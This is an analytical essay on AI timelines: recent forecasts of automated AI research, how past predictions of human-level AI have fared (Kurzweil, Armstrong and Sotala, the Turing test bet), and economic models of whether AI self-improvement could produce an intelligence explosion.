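On 5 November METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, it would by itself make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

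Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

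They checked the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulation runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
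| Davidson's newer toy model, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is also the most doubtful. With Kokotajlo's parameters, which were the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance in the simulation. Keeping only the runs that match this speed-up therefore selects the most extreme ones. If it happens, the world may be on one of the fastest paths, but the model may instead be wrong, which would make the surviving runs a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but could not reach strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

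The other methods provide little independent support because most use data from Anthropic. Outsiders also can't check the central estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

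The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought the group had moved them too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He is cautious because small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates lead to large differences in when it reaches a given level.

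### Company targets and slower forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal, not a probability, and the company benefits if investors and recruits believe it. OpenAI's own figures suggest that current trends alone wouldn't be enough to reach it. If the 50% horizon on its research tasks was a little over two hours in October 2026 and doubles every five months, it will be about 23 hours, or three working days, in March 2028. Progress would have to speed up considerably for an AI to carry out month-long research projects by then.

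The philosopher Toby Ord expects the opposite, a noticeable slowdown from 2027. In his series on AI and computing, he argues that much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers, and from letting models think for longer. Spending on both started low, so developers could multiply it many times in a few years. They can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their budgets, and longer thinking also costs more every time someone uses the model. If he is right, METR's doubling time should lengthen during 2027, and models would become able to complete tasks of a working month around the later dates in the table above, or after them. The measurements up to November 2026 don't yet show this slowdown.

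Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made a more basic objection in September 2026, saying that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that machines will need to learn how the physical world works instead of mainly predicting text. On his view, the horizon could keep doubling on software tasks for years without bringing human-level AI any closer. An automated coder could still arrive as forecast, since writing code may not require the abilities he thinks are missing, but he would not expect it to lead to human-level AI.

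## How accurate have the predictions been?

By most definitions, nobody had built human-level AI by December 2026, so every prediction that it would exist before then has failed. Other predictions, including Vinge's and Kurzweil's, are still open. The table below groups some of the best known by outcome. The entries for the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell come from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), and the entry for Elon Musk comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Both are unsigned sites.

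| Forecaster | Made | Event | Predicted date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Failed (happened in 1997) |
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | 1960 | World population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026 | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine exists | Before 2001 | Failed |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 | Failed |
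| Moravec | 1978 | Hardware equal to a human brain is cheap | About 1988 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Failed |
| Voss | 2007 | Human-level AI | By 2017 | Failed |
| Musk | 2024 | AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Kurzweil | Mid-1980s | A computer beats the world chess champion | By 1998 | Met in 1997 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence exists | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
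| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Superintelligence | End of 2027 | Open, behind schedule |
| Vinge | 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Untestable |
| Yudkowsky | 1998 | He builds a superhuman intelligence within five years, given a huge project and enough computing | None | Untestable |

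Vinge's claim about "means" is untestable because nobody can show that the means exist until someone uses them. If a laboratory created superhuman intelligence in 2029 on computers much like those of 2023, that would suggest the claim was right. Yudkowsky's forecast depended on a project that nobody funded.

Moravec predicted thinking machines around 1988 if software kept pace, but his hardware forecast had no such condition. By his later figures, a good personal computer in 1998 was still 100,000 times too slow. Von Foerster's margin of error runs to 2032, but population would have to be growing by almost 20% a year now to follow a curve that becomes infinite in that year.

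Some of the failures are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Good thought his machine "more probable than not", and a single miss can't refute that. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a list of 29 failures, notes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave only the year he thought most likely, and that Marvin Minsky disputed a magazine's quotation of him. Readers can't use lists like this to work out how often forecasters fail, because the compilers leave out every prediction that came true or is still open.

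### The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied

Estimating how reliable forecasters are requires predictions collected without regard to how they turned out. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used such a collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) by searching literature published since 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Only 15 of those 95 had failed by 2012, and most of the others were still open.

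Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the forecaster's 50% date if there was one, and if the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. This rule reduces Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 to 2017. That is another way to arrive at the popular date, though it makes 2017 the middle of Vinge's window rather than the start, and there is no evidence that the popular date came from it.

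Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they looked at them, because research suggests that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback. Human-level AI is a single event, and someone who predicts it may wait decades to find out whether they were right. The data fitted this expectation, since the experts' dates were often fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about how people choose their dates. One is that people always predict AI will arrive in fifteen to twenty-five years, which is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too late for anyone to check the date during the researcher's career. Of 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell sixteen to twenty-five years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence for the theory, which seems right,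 since two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside that range.

The other theory is the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine formulated in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. They rejected the theory because only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

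AI Impacts later found further evidence against the idea that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. If they did, the young would predict much longer waits than the old. In the corrected data, the correlation between a forecaster's age and predicted wait is −0.017, which is practically zero.

### The error about experts

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', came from a spreadsheet mistake. The finding had suggested that AI researchers had no useful knowledge about when human-level AI would arrive. Grace (2016) showed the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both men agreed. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, explained that he had coded the data in one way and that a misunderstanding about what the codes meant had led to the false conclusion. He noted that Grace could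 find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the mistake mixed experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who relied on experts, which makes the comparison almost meaningless. AI Impacts didn't have time to reclassify everyone, so it used rougher groups (AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and others) and thought their predictions looked fairly different. These differences don't show that experts are more accurate. For example, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, but nobody can yet say which group was closer.

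The corrected data also gives only limited support to the common claim that the founders of AI were wildly optimistic. The six predictions made before 1980 do seem to give systematically earlier dates than later ones. But all six were public statements, and people who make public statements about AI give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that Michie's poll had 63 respondents, who were apparently less optimistic. The poll apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years, so it can't show exactly what they expected, but it is still better evidence than six statements. Simon and Good may be famous partly because they were bolder than their colleagues.

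Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 failed predictions with all the others and found the same pattern of waiting times. They concluded that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. This comparison also has a weakness, because the failed group leaves out the most cautious early forecasters. For example, a prediction from 1970 that AI would arrive in 2040 had not failed by 2012. The comparison therefore can't show how forecasters as a whole have changed.

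### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for particular years, which makes his record much easier to check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% accuracy rate he often cites counts the first two groups as correct. He was still citing it in March 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026).

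Armstrong got a much lower figure in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group rated the same statements through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

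| Graders | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from how they read the predictions. Kurzweil graded his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also counted his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye as true because some military units used them. He counted a prediction as true if an example existed, whereas a volunteer might reasonably expect the device to be in ordinary use.

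Kurzweil says he meant his dates as decades, so he counts predictions that came true a little late as correct. By his account, nobody could buy a translating telephone in June 2009, but apps that did this were popular by December. This is a fair defence of a near miss, although it would also allow his 2029 prediction to come true several years late.

The graders also disagreed about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The passage therefore scores 50% even though its only surprising part was wrong, so a forecaster can raise such a score by adding safe statements.

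The volunteers may have been too harsh in places, because some won't have known how far a technology had spread. But Kurzweil was grading himself, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. He thought even 30% was much better than chance, since many of the predictions were quite specific.

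The volunteers scored Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 lower than those for 2009, as one might expect, since he was looking twenty years ahead instead of ten. He did especially badly on virtual reality, where he expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images convincing enough to make people think the other person was there. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that his software predictions had held up better than those about hardware and biology, though several, such as speech recognition and machine translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only recently. If that pattern continues, his prediction of human-level AI in 2029 is more likely to come true on time than his prediction that tiny robots will connect people's brains to the internet in the early 2030s.

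None of these scores is strong direct evidence about the singularity, because most of the statements concern consumer technology. People still use the 86% figure to support predictions of a singularity. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, traces one repetition of the figure to an article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Its headline wrongly gave 2029 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

### The bet on the Turing test

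In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. He had therefore settled on 2029 before his 2005 book, and he told РИА Новости that he first gave the date in 1999. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

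1. Three judges each interview four candidates by text message for two hours apiece. Three of the candidates are people and one is a computer.
2. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
3. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two or more of the people.

A committee of three settles the details, with one member for each man and a third whom those two choose. Either side can ask for an early session and pay for it, and the last session takes place in 2029.

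Shorter tests have produced several claims of success. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil stood to win the bet, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Later claims that machines have passed the Turing test are much stronger. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Turing had predicted in 1950 that machines would fool 30% of questioners after five minutes by about 2000, so by this measure his date was about 25 years too early. His 30% threshold was fairly low, though, since ELIZA,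 a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was picked as the human 23% of the time in the same experiment.

Researchers in Finland expected the country's language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that in 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, which is about what they would get by guessing.

Other evidence is less favourable to Kurzweil. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. They think it is premature to claim that a machine has passed the test. But they tested GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so it may have done worse because the model was weaker, because the test was stricter, or both.

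The bet gives each judge two hours with the computer, 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen did, so none of these experiments settles it. A judge with two hours can return to earlier answers and probe for contradictions. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of Metaculus, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Even if he wins, the test may no longer show what he wanted it to. The rules treat a pass as a demonstration of human-level intelligence, but a machine that is convincing in conversation for two hours might still be unable to do most jobs.

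Yudkowsky has a bet that comes due at almost the same time, on 1 January 2030. The economist Bryan Caplan paid him in 2017, and Yudkowsky must repay a larger sum if people are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a new bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation. If Colburn values money equally now and later, the bet is good for him only if the world has more than a 50% chance of ending by then. Caplan calls the idea of extinction through AI laughable, but he grants that AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

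### Forecasts that were too cautious

The failed predictions in the table all gave dates that were too early. Since 2021, however, forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's test scores a year ahead. They expected the best system to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored 67.5%.

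Giving forecasters more time and discussion did not make their predictions accurate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The organisers encouraged participants to write persuasive reasons to help others improve their forecasts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

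Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about Kurzweil's bet, made the same mistake when betting his own money. In 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu bet that at most one of a list of advances would happen by the end of 2025. The list included high scores on several tests and a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes. Well before the deadline, one of them commented on the prediction market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would very likely lose, and gave as one reason that his timelines "were simply too long".

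These misses don't show that forecasts of human-level AI are also too late, because tests have clear answers and developers can aim at them once they exist. Forecasts of what AI would do at work have more often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked only the Olympiad gold medal as met. The four misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025. The site chooses "the loudest public predictions", so these five cases are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern described earlier, in which agents do much better on METR's tasks than on OpenAI's real research work.

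### The first grades for *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, could start checking it within a year because it describes events month by month. In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they revised this to about 75%, which means that a year of progress in the scenario takes about sixteen months in reality.

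The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in the middle of 2029, and at 75%, in late 2028. But the percentage may not stay constant. The scenario speeds up because AI takes over more of the research, so if that feedback is weaker than the authors assumed, events will fall further behind each year. Lifland and his colleagues expect the reverse, since their November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would require events to catch up with the scenario.

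Like Kurzweil, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they reported that events had moved more slowly than their scenario predicted, so generous grading is less of a worry. A bigger limitation is that the grades cover 2025, when the scenario's AI companies build better agents and larger data centres, as most observers expected real companies to do. Those grades can't test the scenario's distinctive claim that automated research then produces superintelligence within a year.

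### Do failed dates count against later ones?

The simplest argument from this record is that people have always predicted human-level AI too early, so they are probably doing so again. One can even put a number on it. Researchers have pursued human-level AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, one of the five famous cases that Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examine. Suppose that success is equally likely every year, and that to begin with we have no idea how likely. Then after n years of failure, the chance of success in the next m years is

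m / (n + m + 1).

After 70 years without human-level AI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 4/75 chance, or about 5%, that it will arrive from 2027 to 2030.

But it may be better to count research effort than years, because a year of AI research in 1975 involved a few hundred people and very slow computers. If each unit of effort is equally likely to succeed, and the total effort ever spent doubles every two years, the next four years will contain three times as much effort as all previous years combined. The same rule then gives a chance of about 75%. This figure is no more reliable than the 5%, because later effort may achieve less per unit and the doubling time is only an illustration. Both calculations use the same record of failure, so that record alone can't settle the question.

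Counting failures also has a logical problem. Until someone builds human-level AI, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed, whatever method produced it. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, Simon's predicted date of 1985 and Voss's of 2017 would still be wrong, and a sceptic in 2029 could have pointed to an unbroken series of failures.

People who expect AI soon can add that the evidence has changed. When Good made his prediction, no machine could hold a conversation or write a useful program. Now some systems pass short Turing tests, and forecasters can extrapolate from measurements. Their recent errors about test scores have mostly been underestimates. They also get some of the quick feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing, since anyone can compare *AI 2027* with events after a few months.

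This is a good reply to someone who treats a forecast from 2026 as equivalent to one from 1965, but a weaker one to a sceptic who looks at why the earlier forecasts failed. Moravec also had measurements, and computers kept getting faster for decades, much as he expected. He wrongly assumed that thinking machines would follow once the hardware was fast enough. Kurzweil's chess prediction succeeded because faster computers played better chess, but the computer's victory in 1997 did not obviously bring human-level AI any closer.

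Today's forecasts have a similar weakness. Even if METR's time horizon keeps doubling on schedule, forecasters still have to assume how long a horizon an AI needs to replace a researcher. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one after seeing one new model. We can't use past predictions to check the new figure, because nobody has yet built an AI that can do the job.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded from the record that forecasters should be much less certain, which doesn't mean they should choose later dates. Someone who moves a forecast from 2030 to 2060 only because earlier forecasters were wrong is still claiming to know more than the record supports.

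## Would human-level AI set off an intelligence explosion?

Human-level AI would let a company add researchers by copying software. Whether that would set off an intelligence explosion depends on whether the new researchers would improve AI faster than further improvements become harder to find. Some published estimates imply that they would, and others that they would not. By late 2026 AI was clearly speeding up AI research, but that could happen whether or not an explosion follows.

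### Chalmers's version of the argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to fill gaps in Good's argument. He uses "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
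3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept his whole argument and still reject every forecast for 2027 to 2030.

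He expects AI partly because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should eventually be able to produce it too. He expects AI+ to follow if developers build AI by a method they can extend, for example by training a larger model or using better data.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is the most doubtful. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, then after fifty generations the latest AI is 117 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started.

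The thesis could fail if better minds are harder to improve, since each generation would then need more ability to match the previous gain. Chalmers thought rejecting the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he expressed mild disappointment that none of the commentators on his article had concentrated on it.

Even if the thesis is true, it leaves open how long each generation takes. If each took ten years, the fifty generations above would take five centuries. An essay on the blog of Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy, makes a similar point with a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially without its owner ever experiencing a "wealth explosion". It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Later researchers therefore mostly replace intelligence with something they can measure, and study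 how long each improvement takes.

### When does each doubling come sooner?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Economists now often express a version of this as r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

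Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company gets from a given set of chips. If it doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the computers it already owns. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

1. To double efficiency once, researchers have to multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r).
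2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.
3. Each doubling also gives the company twice as many AI researchers.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 times the length of the first. With r = 1, research gets harder exactly as fast as the workforce grows, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. Good's explosion therefore happens only if r is greater than one.

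The formula assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so that doubling their number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, the factor for r = 2 becomes 0.84, and the series ends after 6.3 times the length of the first doubling instead of 3.4 times. The threshold is still r = 1, but the explosion takes longer to build up.

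*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives another reason the infinity is unrealistic. Ord argues that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time needed to go around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. With r = 2 and a first doubling that takes a year, the tenth doubling takes 16 days and the twentieth takes 12 hours, which is too short to train and test a large model today.

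Ord's point is a stronger argument against growth reaching infinity than against an explosion. If no doubling could take less than a month, growth in this example would settle into monthly doublings after the first eight doublings. Efficiency would then multiply by about 4,000 every year until something else stopped it. That would be a singularity by Vinge's standard, though not a mathematical one.

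### Estimates of r

To estimate r, economists usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that both have been tripling every year, which makes r equal to one. They also cite an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted, which would make r about 2.1 with the same growth in effort.

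The organisation Forethought did much of the work that brought r into the debate. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden developed this into a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Besides r, their model depends on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, how much researchers get in each other's way, and how far software is from its limits.

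The table uses a list of estimates from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), including Tadepalli's own. The last column uses the formula above to show how long ten doublings of software efficiency would take, as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Estimate | Data | Central r | Range | Time for ten doublings |
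|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 5.7 |
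| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the falling cost of a fixed test score | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 8.2 |

Most of the central values are above one, which favours an explosion, but the ranges are too wide for this to be reliable. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings would take ten months at the top of Davidson and Houlden's range and about 6,000 years at the bottom.

The lowest central value comes from the chess estimate by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Chess programs are well documented but may be a poor guide to language models. The estimates for language models themselves cover far fewer years.

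These estimates also come from a period when companies were buying many more chips. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to larger experiments, in which case r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, an estimate that counts only reductions in the computing needed to match an old result leaves out gains in what AI can do, which makes r too low. The value of r could also change over time. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can double in efficiency only once more.

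### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that have too little support, even from its leading philosophical defences, including those of Chalmers and Bostrom. He notes that good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually stop any growth. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance.

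Computer chips are the usual example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But over that period, transistor density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. That puts r at around five, well above the threshold for an explosion.

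Diminishing returns alone therefore can't rule out an explosion. The dispute is over how fast returns diminish, which is also the substance of Eth and Davidson's case. But the transistor example doesn't show that an explosion will happen. Transistors never did the research on transistors, so engineers never tested whether a technology could drive its own improvement.

Thorstad's point about performance partly depends on the scale. Chess programs gained rating points at a steady pace while computing power grew exponentially. On the standard chess scale, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The same improvement can look slow in rating points and fast in odds, and neither scale measures how good a machine is at AI research.

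His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. He attacks the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Estimates of r from 0.4 to 4 can neither establish nor refute this, so they support suspending judgment more than confidently rejecting it. His conclusion is also compatible with a smaller speed-up. AI research could go ten times as fast for a year, which would be very disruptive, and then run into the limits he describes.

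### Does scarce computing power block the software loop?

AIs that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments.

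Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour, written σ, which measures how easily one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is well above one, a company with few chips can compensate with more research labour. When σ is zero, the scarcer input limits progress, and a million extra researchers add nothing if they have no chips for their experiments.

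Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline version, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. The other version accounts for the growth of frontier models, which means that a realistic test of an idea takes a larger experiment every year. In that version σ is close to zero, so labour can hardly replace computing and a shortage of chips could stop an explosion. Whitfill and Wu had little data on companies' research computing and wages, and they present the work as a first estimate.

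Which version is more realistic depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. People who expect an explosion can argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that every gain in efficiency also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Sceptics can point to an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that improved algorithms made training 2.5 times as efficient each year for frontier models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If the best ideas only help at a large scale, a company with a fixed number of chips would gradually run out of useful experiments to run on them.

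Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training computing multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training computing. Once the algorithms are good enough for the available chips, improving them further has no effect. But Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation of Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they knew more chips were coming. If the supply had stopped growing, they might have looked for different algorithms.

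Historical data can't easily settle this, because companies increased staff and chips at the same time. A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, and also a much cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

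### More researchers or better ones?

The standard model, which has a single r, treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and he separates two kinds of progress that r combines. *Efficiency* is how much research AI gets done per chip on tasks it can already do, and *capability* is the share of research tasks it can do.

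In his model, an explosion needs AI both to take over more of the research tasks and to become more efficient at them. If AI does 90% of the work instantly but people need as long as before for the remaining 10%, research is only ten times as fast, and it gets no faster until AI takes over more of their tasks. If AI instead learns to do every task but never gets more efficient, the company can run only a fixed number of AI researchers, and their progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

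Tadepalli estimated the growth in capability from METR's time horizons. He assumed that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, and that the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of 96 tasks METR timed people doing. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still had to do. He counted only about half of the horizon's growth because the rest came from larger training runs.

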